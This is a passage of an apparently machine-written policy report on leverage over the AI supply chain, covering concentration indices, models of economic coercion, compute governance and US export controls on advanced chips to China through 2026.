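# Less visible leverage points in the AI supply chain: chip inputs, electricity, visas and orbital licences

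## The layers of the AI supply chain and what counts as leverage

The AI supply chain is the set of goods, services and skills that organisations need to build and run artificial intelligence systems. It begins with mined metals and ends with trained models, and includes chip factories, data centres, power lines and researchers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them, places the greatest demands on the chain.

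Every frontier AI developer depends on suppliers, and many of those suppliers need a licence, a permit or an export approval from a public authority. This gives governing actors (states, regulators, alliances and international bodies that can set terms for others) a possible way to influence frontier AI without writing rules for the models themselves. The best-known attempt is the American restriction on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Memory chips, little-known metals, grid connections, visas and satellite licences have received far less scrutiny as levers, and it is unclear whether any of them would work as well.

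### The chain in order

Governments have not settled what the AI supply chain includes. In *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) urges the US government to agree on a definition, because a very broad one leaves no priorities and a very narrow one misses risks. The table runs from raw inputs ("upstream") to the finished model ("downstream"). Most of its market shares come from Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economist's compilation of figures as of July 2026, and the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The examples in the last rows follow *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), who used public documents to build a dataset of links between AI organisations.

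| Layer | What it does | Who supplies it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Provide the metals in chips, magnets and cables | China for 99% of primary gallium and 87% of silicon metal; Chile, Congo and Peru lead in copper mining | Akimitsu |
| Wafers, chemicals and gases | Form the silicon disc under each chip and the substances that coat, etch and clean it | Five firms for about 90% of wafers; specialist firms for the rest | Akimitsu |
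| Lithography machines | Print circuit patterns on the wafer with light | ASML of the Netherlands, alone, for the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) type that the newest chips need | OECD |
| Design software | Lets engineers lay out and check a chip before production | Cadence, Synopsys and Arm for more than 60% | OECD |
| Processor design | Produces accelerators, chips for the parallel arithmetic of training and running models | Nvidia for over 80% of the graphics-type chips (GPUs) used in AI; AMD; Google and Amazon for their own use | OECD |
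| Fabrication | Turns the design into a physical processor | TSMC of Taiwan for about 90% of the most advanced contract production | OECD |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Feeds data to the processor from stacked chips beside it | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory into one working accelerator | TSMC for about 90% | Akimitsu |
| Data centres | House, connect and cool thousands of accelerators | Large cloud firms; specialists such as CoreWeave and Crusoe | OECD |
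| Electricity | Runs the chips and the cooling | Utilities, power plants under long contracts, generators on site | OECD |
| Cloud services | Rent out computing time | Amazon, Microsoft and Google for 63% together | Akimitsu |
| Training data | Gives the model material to learn from | The public internet; data firms such as Scale AI and Mercor | Cen and colleagues |
| Researchers and engineers | Design and run the training | Universities, public laboratories and rival firms | Cen and colleagues |
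| Models | Do the task the user wants | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and others | Cen and colleagues |

Cen and colleagues, whose data cover about 9,700 organisations, treat the supply chain as a network rather than a list, because one company often operates in several layers and some links run in both directions or in loops. Investment also connects distant layers. In 2025 ASML led a funding round in the French model developer Mistral, investing 1.3 billion euros for a share of roughly 11 percent. A count of suppliers also hides dependencies between layers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers rely on the same factory, packaging line or memory supplier.

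### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and leverage

A chokepoint is an input with few or no substitutes whose supply one actor can cut off. Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy* (2026) uses the word in nearly this sense, with China's rare earths, advanced AI chips and the US dollar as its examples. A bottleneck is an input in short supply, whether or not anyone can control who gets it. Writers on supply chains often treat the two as the same thing.

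Copper is a bottleneck that nobody directs. The business news site CTech puts the needs of an AI data centre at up to 50,000 tons, against 15,000 for a traditional one. The world price more than doubled, on Akimitsu's figures, from about 6,175 dollars a tonne in 2020 to about 13,070 in the first half of 2026. But Chile, the largest producer, mines only 23 percent of the total, and no country holds even a fifth of the reserves. If Chile held copper back, mines elsewhere would gradually sell more at the higher price. AI developers would pay more and perhaps build later, and no government could choose which of them went without. (Refining is less scattered, with China at 48 percent, so the example is not perfectly clean.)

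Gallium is close to the reverse. It is a by-product of alumina refining, and its source material is common, but China produces almost all of it because producers elsewhere shut down when cheaper Chinese supply appeared. The gallium in a chip costs so little that a higher price would barely change the cost of an accelerator. Losing the supply altogether could stop production, and the Chinese government could cause that.

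Leverage is the ability to change what a developer does by granting, withholding or attaching conditions to something the developer needs. Companies have it as well as governments. For example, a chipmaker with more orders than capacity decides whose order to fill first. A government usually has to work through such a company, so it needs a legal instrument that binds the supplier, and it has to be willing to bear the commercial damage. *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay on European technology policy, describes ASML as perhaps the clearest European chokepoint but still finds a large gap between having leverage and using it well. It also raises the concern that using the chokepoint might weaken it. That seems right in general, since anyone who loses access has a new reason to pay for a substitute.

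### Hubs, and who has authority over them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, sets out the standard theory of this kind of power. They argue that as global networks grow, businesses looking for efficiency converge on a few intermediaries and newcomers attach themselves to whoever already has the most connections, until most traffic runs through a handful of hubs. Businesses build these hubs for their own reasons, and states later discover that they can use them for coercion.

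A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information about what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can watch everyone. It can also deny an adversary the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it had great difficulty moving money across borders. If they agreed, the United States and its European allies could obtain information from SWIFT and cut others off from it.

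To do either, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Washington needed the Europeans' help with SWIFT because the organisation has its headquarters near Brussels. On the internet, the United States had jurisdiction over the central companies and exchange points, and it had the legal machinery to demand data from them. But it had no institutions that would let it demand the removal of other countries from the network, so it could watch them but not exclude them. A country may therefore host a critical supplier and still lack leverage, because it has no law that reaches the supplier or because domestic opposition blocks the law's use.

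The theory needs some care when applied to AI inputs. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers, which rules out copper. They also define hubs by number of connections, which is a poor guide to which firms in a manufacturing chain are hard to replace. Cen and colleagues ranked organisations in the chip and computing part of their network by links to organisations outside their own cluster. Nvidia came first with 165 links and TSMC eighth with 27. ASML was not in the top ten, although every manufacturer of AI accelerators uses its machines. ASML has few customers, and the researchers began their search from 36 model developers, which makes it easy to undercount firms far upstream.

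### Why computing power became the standard case

Much of the later debate goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They compare the inputs to AI (data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute") and conclude that compute is the one a policymaker could realistically govern. They credit Tim Hwang with an earlier version of this idea in 2018. They base their conclusion on four properties of compute.

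Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot run different jobs on the same capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to RSA encryption. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas researchers' skill has no comparable unit. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, since most advanced AI chips come from TSMC, which depends on ASML.

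Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate algorithms "low" for detectability and excludability, data "low" for detectability and concentration, and talent "low" for quantifiability. Every other rating is "medium". These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Sastry and colleagues also admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of computing, tilts the analysis toward their conclusion.

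The four properties match Farrell and Newman's two effects fairly well. Detectability and quantifiability help a state monitor others, while excludability and concentration help it cut them off. But banks use SWIFT each time they send a payment message, whereas a chipmaker hands over an accelerator once, and the buyer then decides who uses it. A government that relies on chip sales alone therefore loses most of its leverage once the chips are sold. Cloud services and electricity offer more lasting leverage because developers need them continuously.

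Leverage over compute has other limits. Satellite images may show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous specialised models need little to begin with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or restricting chips through the hardware itself. It warns that important ones need years of research, while the window in which concentrated chipmaking makes them practicable is narrowing.

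### Slowing a rival, steering a developer, seeing what is being built

Arguments about leverage over AI often run together aims that call for different tools.

A government that wants to slow a foreign rival needs an input that the rival cannot make or buy elsewhere for some years. It also needs authority over the supplier, since it has none over the rival. Denying the input outright makes sense for this purpose and does not require the rival's consent. Advanced lithography is well suited to this because a new supplier would need many years to catch up.

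Steering a domestic developer is different because a government rarely wants to stop its own companies altogether. The useful tool is conditional access, which means granting the input on terms about the recipient's conduct. The input need not be rare worldwide, as long as the developer wants to build in a particular place and needs that government's permission to do so. A developer with other sites to choose from may simply leave. In 2026, according to a news report in Cen and colleagues' dataset, the developer xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove its temporary turbines by July 2027. This leverage was real but limited, because the agreement changed where xAI gets its power but, as reported, sets no terms for the models it trains.

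Coverage matters more than scarcity when the aim is to see what developers are building. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips and a duty on cloud providers to report large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which builds on their paper, says governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. A register with many gaps would not let governments rule it out.

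These aims can conflict. A country that loses access to foreign chips has reason to smuggle them or build its own, and both make its computing power harder for outsiders to measure. Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and decoupling among the risks of governing compute.

### From accelerators to less visible inputs

Accelerators and lithography machines drew attention first because they come closest to having all four properties. Nvidia is an American company and ASML is based in an allied country, so Washington could restrict Nvidia through its own law and ASML partly through persuasion. Large accelerators also have few buyers outside AI, so a government can restrict them without harming most of the electronics industry. Brackett thinks leading-edge GPUs now get disproportionate attention, at the expense of packaging, minerals and other types of chip. Akimitsu finds that competition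 authorities have mostly studied models and cloud services, the least concentrated layers he measured. The most concentrated layers are upstream and under foreign or state control, where merger law cannot reach them.

The search for leverage has since widened to other inputs. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* examines the electrical equipment that data centres need, whether they draw on the grid or generate their own power. Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle* counts eight categories of input in shortage in early 2026, with waits from 20 to more than 128 weeks. The affected goods include helium, substrate materials, power components and optics. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises middle powers, which cannot build the entire chain, to develop leverage in selected parts of it. Sastry and colleagues mention student and work visas as one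 of the few ways governments already control access to talent, though a contentious one. Plans for data centres in orbit would make satellite and spectrum licences another source of leverage.

Much of this work, however, looks for bottlenecks so that someone can clear them. RAND's researchers ask how equipment shortages could keep the US grid from meeting AI demand by 2030, and trade publications advise buyers on how to stay on schedule. A governing actor could use the same input as a lever only if it could decide who waits, and a long delivery time is not evidence that it can.

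## How leverage over a supply chain is measured

Delivery times show that an input is scarce. To find out whether anyone could withhold it, economists usually start by counting the suppliers and weighting them by size. This measures how concentrated the market is but not how much leverage a particular government has, so newer studies estimate what a buyer would lose if a given country stopped selling.

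### Concentration and its standard index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the usual measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it, which is often easier to picture.

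Competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, American merger guidelines first set thresholds for it in 1982 and called any market above 1,800 "highly concentrated". The agencies raised that threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and lowered it again to 1,800 in 2023.

Akimitsu scores most layers of the AI supply chain on this scale. The table lists some of his scores as of July 2026, with the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers calculated from each.

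| Layer | Unit counted | Largest share | HHI | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | Companies | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Copper mining | Countries | Chile, 23% | 1,206 | 8.3 |
| Cloud services | Companies | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Companies | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | China, 79% | 6,241 | 1.6 |
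| Advanced packaging | Companies | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | Companies | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The scores vary in reliability. The figure for model usage covers a single day on one platform, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to models from many companies, so it leaves out people who use a chatbot through its maker's own app. The cloud score uses revenue because nobody publishes installed computing capacity on a comparable basis. Several chip figures are analysts' estimates, whereas the gallium figure comes from official American statistics. Akimitsu labels each number as measured, derived, modelled or proxy so that readers can give less weight to the weaker ones.

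Each score leaves out the squared market shares of small suppliers that a source reports only as a group, so it is a minimum. The omission has a limited effect. The score of 8,100 for packaging is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share, and it would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival held the remaining 10 percent.

Electricity has no score. The scarce thing there is a connection to the grid, and no seller's market share describes a queue.

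A bigger difficulty is that the table counts companies in some rows and countries in others. Akimitsu scores China's 90 percent of rare-earth processing at 8,100, exactly the same as TSMC's 90 percent of packaging, although a company that lives from its sales and a government with a foreign policy are very different suppliers. The choice of unit can also reverse the picture of a layer. Counted by developer, the organisations that release frontier models score around 490. Counted by the developer's country, they score about 5,539, up from 2,977 in 2023, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. (The latest figure covers only 23 models released up to July 2026, so it may move.)

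Economists have long warned against inferring power from a concentration score alone, and Akimitsu reports their warnings himself. Carl Shapiro points out that a firm may have a large market share because it is efficient. A large share also gives little power over price where new firms can enter easily or where the buyer is strong. Steven Berry and his co-authors call for studying the particular industry before drawing conclusions about market power. Measured concentration also depends on how the market's boundary is drawn. One study of the United States found that national concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 while local concentration fell.

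Akimitsu replies that the boundary is not in doubt because his layers are single physical steps that a buyer cannot work around. That is convincing for EUV machines but much less so for cobalt. China refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt, but buyers could switch to cobalt-free batteries instead of finding another refinery, and those batteries grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025.

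### One market, three scores

High-bandwidth memory shows how far the answer depends on who acts. Akimitsu gives the largest of its three makers about 57 percent and the market as a whole a score of 4,174, which implies shares of roughly 22 and 21 percent for the other two. Wccftech's *The Tables Are Turning for Samsung in the HBM Market* supports this inference, with a report that Samsung had 22 percent in the third quarter of 2025, a little ahead of Micron. By company, then, the sum is

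57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174.

SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and Micron is American. If the South Korean government could direct both of its companies, the market would have two suppliers, with 79 and 21 percent:

79² + 21² = 6,241 + 441 = 6,682.

If Seoul and Washington acted together, there would be one supplier and the score would be 10,000. Production and sales are the same in all three calculations.

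Company shares also shift quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Samsung, SK Hynix Rally on Partnership With OpenAI for Stargate Project* puts SK Hynix at 62 percent, Micron at 21 and Samsung at 17 for the second quarter of 2025. Those shares give a company score of 4,574, about 400 points higher than Akimitsu's, but the country score is still 6,682. The difference would matter to a chip designer choosing between the two Korean firms, but not to a government that has to deal with Seoul.

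Even the country score of 6,682 does not distinguish South Korea's position from that of the United States. That requires the control share, which is the fraction of supply that a governing actor can withhold. On these figures, it is 79 percent for South Korea, 21 percent for the United States and 100 percent for the two together.

Counting a company under the country of its headquarters gives only a first estimate of the control share. A government may lack the legal power to direct its own exporters, or it may be able to influence other countries' exporters too. For example, TSMC, which a table of market shares would count under Taiwan, complied with an American ban on chip exports to Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized* (Farrell and Newman, 2022), it did so because it feared losing access to American design software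 and intellectual property.

### Expensive inputs and cheap ones

Control over an input can hurt a buyer through a higher price or through the loss of the input itself. Which of them matters depends largely on the input's cost share, meaning the part of a product's total cost that goes on that input. Akimitsu writes it as

θ = p × x / C,

where p is the input's price, x the quantity in one unit of the product and C the cost of that unit. For small changes, a 1 percent rise in the price of the input raises the cost of the product by θ percent.

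Suppose one input makes up 30 percent of a product's cost and another makes up 0.1 percent. If the price of the first doubles, the product costs up to 30 percent more to make, and the manufacturer has to raise its own price or redesign the product. If the price of the second doubles, the product costs 0.1 percent more, and even a tenfold increase adds less than 1 percent. But if the second input is indispensable and its supply falls to zero, the manufacturer cannot make the product at any price.

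Gallium is an input of the second kind, as are the other minerals in computing hardware. Taxing one of these minerals would do almost nothing to change what AI developers do, so a government that wants to influence them this way has to be able to refuse delivery. Electricity is a partial exception because it is the largest operating cost of running a model. But it is still a small part of the full cost once the hardware is included, and a developer that has already paid for its chips would presumably accept higher electricity prices to keep them running.

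A low cost share also helps buyers, because those who need only small amounts of a cheap material can afford to store plenty of it or pay a new producer many times the old price. Akimitsu recommends strategic stockpiles of materials that other countries could not soon replace, including tungsten and processed rare earths. An export ban on a cheap input may therefore hurt buyers only after their stocks run out, and analysts can't tell from market shares when that would be.

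### The loss a buyer would pay to avoid

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a state's power over a foreign company by how much the company would lose without the inputs the state controls. The state has no legislative authority over the company, so it can only threaten to withhold those inputs if the company refuses a demand. The company will comply as long as compliance costs less than losing the inputs, so the size of that loss limits what the state can demand.

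They build on Albert Hirschman, who designed what became the HHI in 1945 to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. Their own formula differs from his index because it includes the ease of switching to another supplier. Its core concerns the set of suppliers from which a country imports some good. If a state withholds a share ω of those imports, the price index of the set rises by a factor of

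(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1)).

The price index is the cost of getting the same use out of the imports as before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If a supplier's price rises 1 percent relative to its rivals' prices, its sales fall relative to theirs by about 6 percent when σ is 6, but by only about 2 percent when σ is 2, because buyers then find the alternatives less suitable.

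The formula comes from a standard model of demand in which buyers value variety. The price index contains a sum to which each supplier contributes in proportion to its share of spending. When suppliers with a combined share ω drop out, a fraction 1 − ω of the sum remains, and the exponent converts this loss of choice into an equivalent rise in price. The factors below follow from this formula.

| Share of imports withheld (ω) | Price factor if switching is fairly easy (σ = 6) | Price factor if switching is hard (σ = 2) |
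|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 100 |

A supplier's power rises slowly with its share of supply at first, then very steeply. When switching is hard, going from 85 to 95 percent triples the damage, and the last few points before a complete monopoly add more than all the earlier ones combined. At 100 percent the damage factor has no upper limit. For a buyer that imports all its high-bandwidth memory in the proportions of world sales, and with σ at 2, the formula gives a factor of about 1.3 if only the United States withdraws and 4.8 if only South Korea does. If both withdraw, the buyer has no supplier left and the factor is infinite.

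The result is very sensitive to σ, and nobody knows σ for most AI inputs. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, and call the parameter notoriously difficult to estimate. The low figure for finance leads to their main finding from 2019 trade data, that American power over other countries relies heavily on financial services while China's comes almost entirely from manufactured goods. They calculate each country's power alone and again as part of a coalition. The United States and its allies together often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services, a range in which power rises steeply with share.

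The complete measure used by Clayton and colleagues also includes how much of the input the buyer can get at home and how much it spends on the input overall. Suppose a country's producers spend 1 percent of their budget on some good, and a foreign state controls 95 percent of the imports. With the paper's parameters for goods, a cutoff would cost these producers about 2.4 percent of their profits if they imported all of the good, but only about 0.9 percent if they bought half of it at home. Domestic supply greatly reduces the loss even though it is a rather poor substitute for the imports in this calculation.

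The simplified formula that Clayton and colleagues estimate creates a problem for inputs like gallium. It makes the loss proportional to spending, so a material that accounts for a ten-thousandth of the budget comes out as almost harmless unless the control is total. Akimitsu's argument about cost share leads to the opposite conclusion. They differ because the simplified formula assumes that producers can make up for less of one input with more of another, and a chipmaker cannot make up for missing gallium with extra copper. The general formula has a parameter for this, but the main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services into one group. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that such grouping can hide China's control of rare earths and other minerals important for chips.

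They also assume that producers have had time to reorganise their purchases as well as they can in the medium run, and that the buyer is too small to move world prices. The first weeks after a cutoff would be worse than the formula implies. When the target is as large as China or the United States, its search for other suppliers would raise prices for everyone, including the state that imposed the cutoff.

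Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, make nearly the opposite assumptions. Prices stay fixed, inputs are complements, and buyers who lose a supplier turn to their remaining ones in proportion to what they already bought from each. Some of the lost trade is not replaced. They define power as a country's capacity to harm another more than itself by ending trade between them. They simulate ending trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies and compare the losses on the two sides.

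In the median pair of countries, one would lose more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other in a rupture. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of theirs in a rupture with the United States, which would lose about 1 percent or less. Trade deficits explain almost none of this gap. Most of it comes from size, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

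Neither the HHI nor the control share includes the sender's own loss from cutting off supply, which affects whether its threat is believable. A country that earns much of its income from one export will hesitate to stop selling it, however few competitors it has. This idea is easier to apply to AI inputs than Bhattathiripad and Veetil's figures, which cover fifty broad industries and so cannot isolate a single metal or type of memory chip.

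### Why using leverage can weaken it

A threat gives its target a reason to find another supplier. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, governments anticipate coercion, subsidise domestic alternatives and restrict use of the dominant country's product. Because each ignores the effect on the others, together they give up too much of the benefit of trade. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely and all end up worse off. The dominant country can do better by committing in advance to limit its demands, for example through an international organisation, because other countries then remain customers.

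Because the curve is steep, this erosion sharply reduces the dominant supplier's power. With σ at 1.78, a fall in the control share from 90 to 80 percent reduces the price factor from about 19 to about 8. The new supplier does not gain the lost power, because its own share is still small. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a country can become considerably more secure by moving a modest part of its purchases, provided it picks the inputs where one supplier has almost total control.

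History only partly supports this theoretical result. The clearest case in Farrell and Newman's account is satellite navigation. GPS has military origins and remains under US federal control, so Russia, China and the European Union each spent billions of dollars on their own systems.

Japan's pressure on South Korea in 2019 had a less clear outcome. After South Korean courts ruled that Japan might be liable for its wartime use of forced labour, Japan threatened the supply of chemicals that Samsung and others relied on. Japan made 90 percent of these chemicals. South Korea subsidised domestic producers, but by 2022 it was still struggling to reduce its dependence, partly because companies prefer to stay with established suppliers.

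China's share of world rare earth production seems to have fallen and then risen since it halted shipments to Japan in 2010. Farrell and Newman report that it fell from a near monopoly to slightly under 60 percent. Akimitsu puts it at 69 percent of mining in 2025 and 90 percent of processing in 2024. The two sources may not count the same way, but China does not seem to have destroyed its leverage by using it once.

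Akimitsu attributes the slow response to the risks of building a new refinery. A newcomer needs raw material, customers and protection from an incumbent that can cut its price below cost until the newcomer fails. The incumbent can also refine more cheaply after years of practice. Private investors therefore stay away even when everyone agrees that the dependence is dangerous. Governments can make the investment more attractive by guaranteeing purchases or a minimum price, which means paying for the alternative over many years. Leverage probably erodes fastest where the target is a rich state that expects further threats, and may erode very little if cheap supplies return after a one-time scare.

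### Pressure on companies and pressure on governments

The formulas above treat the target as a whole country, but a state can also threaten individual companies. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML as an example. To stop sales of advanced lithography machines to China, Washington could press ASML directly or press the Dutch government to impose export controls.

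Companies can be easier to pressure than their government because each one considers only its own costs. Suppose a state wants firms in a small country to give up a rival's communications technology that becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Each firm that gives it up makes it slightly less useful to the rest, who then have less to lose by giving it up too. The threatening state benefits because no single firm takes this effect into account. The country's government would, and it would hold out for more.

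Pressing the government has a different advantage, because a threat to the whole country combines the losses of its industries. In an invented example, one industry would lose 100 million dollars without the threatening state's product but does not use the rival technology. A second industry would lose only 20 million without the product and earns 60 million from the rival technology. Leaving aside the effect of each firm on the others, a threat against the second industry alone fails, because it would lose less by giving up the product than by giving up the rival technology. A threat to cut off the whole country puts 120 million at risk, so its government would rather order the second industry to comply and lose the 60 million.

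Clayton and colleagues find that a state does better to pressure companies directly when it has a strong hold on the firms whose conduct it wants to change. It does better to pressure their government when its hold is on another part of the economy, and when it cares a great deal about the outcome. For simplicity, the model assumes that a government does nothing to protect its firms from pressure, and that a government that gives in can make its firms do anything. Neither assumption is quite true of the Netherlands. Still, the distinction applies directly to AI, where a government's strongest hold is often on a chip or cloud company rather than on the developer whose conduct it wants to influence.

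### Five questions for the cases

None of these measures was designed for a decision about one input and a handful of AI developers. The HHI does not identify who can act, and the price formula leaves out law and the time it takes to build a factory. Clayton and colleagues list construction time and longer value chains among the things future estimates should include. Market share means little for a visa or a satellite licence, because the state itself is the supplier. This report therefore compares the following cases on five questions, with numbers where they exist.

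Leverage over a supply chain can be measured by asking what share of an input an actor controls and what the developer could use instead. The answers depend on how widely one draws the boundary of the market. A state regulator may have authority over every connection to its own grid but control only a small share of the sites where a company could build a data centre. Substitutes include designs that do not need the input, such as cobalt-free batteries.

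Replacement time is how long those cut off need to find a substitute or work around the restriction. For minerals, the location of reserves offers some guidance. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite, so its position depends on factories that others could in principle build. A new mine commonly takes a decade or more from discovery to production, including four to five years of construction, and refineries are also slow to build. Even a short delay can matter in AI. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used in training has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, a developer unable to expand for three years would have one sixty-fourth of the computing power of competitors that kept pace.

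Legal reach is whether the actor has an instrument that binds the supplier or the user and would survive a challenge in court. Even if a country's companies hold a large control share, its government cannot use that share as leverage without such an instrument. The right instrument can sometimes also give a government leverage over a product its country does not make, as it did for the United States when TSMC stopped supplying Russia.

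Selectivity is the degree to which restricting an input spares its other users. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska and his companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal. As Farrell and Newman recount, it soon became clear that the sanctions might devastate European carmakers, and Washington effectively unwound part of them in return for Deripaska reducing his ownership stake. Aluminium is too widely used to be a good means of putting pressure on one man. An input that only frontier developers buy in quantity would be far easier to use as leverage.

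The last question is whether the actor can offer conditional access instead of refusing the input outright. To do this, it must be able to check compliance and treat recipients individually, so that a developer that complies keeps its supply even when a competitor fails to comply. The terms cannot be worse for the developer than losing the input, and they hold only as long as the developer needs the next delivery, renewal or permit.

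## US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China come closest to a full test of leverage over an AI input. American law reaches both Nvidia, which dominates the design of these chips, and TSMC, which dominates their production. Since October 2022 the US government has used this legal reach to block chip sales, then to allow some sales on conditions, and in November 2026 to restrict the renting of chips in other countries.

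### Performance thresholds, foreign-made chips and lithography

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination or customer must ask BIS for a licence. BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

BIS decides which chips to list mainly by their speed. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP). According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the latest rule, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the work of a neural network consists largely of such steps. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989.5 trillion of them a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score, counted in trillions,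 is

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, scores 36,000. Including bit length makes scores comparable across bit lengths, since a chip that handles 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones gets the same score for both.

A manufacturer can also use a published threshold to work out what it may still sell. Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, specifically for China under the earlier restrictions, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

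Most advanced chips come from Taiwan and can reach China without passing through the United States. The United States controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export law to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Advanced chip factories use American design software and machines, so the rule covers almost any chip that matters for frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced computing in the November 2026 revision, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

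Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep China from producing equivalent chips itself. The most important cover ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML needs Dutch export licences, so blocking their sale to China depends on the Dutch government as well as on American pressure. Chinese factories can still print fairly small circuits with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing a layer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. ASML still sells them some of these older machines. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, puts China's share of ASML's revenue at about 20 percent for 2026.

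### From refusal to conditional sales

BIS issued the first controls in October 2022. A year later it widened them and also barred chip exports to third countries when the chips were meant for companies headquartered in China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026.

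Policy on sales to China itself also changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government required licences for sales of chips including Nvidia's H20, and Nvidia disclosed a related charge of 5.5 billion dollars. A few months later the government allowed H20 sales again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would take a 25 percent cut. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* attributes the change to a view among officials that selling an older generation of chips, while withholding Blackwell and its successor Rubin, could slow China's push for independence.

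In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
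- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips incurred a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country on their way to China.

The detailed conditions on access cover quantity, route and buyer, but none concerns how the buyer trains or tests its models.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

Chinese companies received far fewer of Nvidia's H200 chips than Washington approved. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful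 H200 AI chips* (2026).

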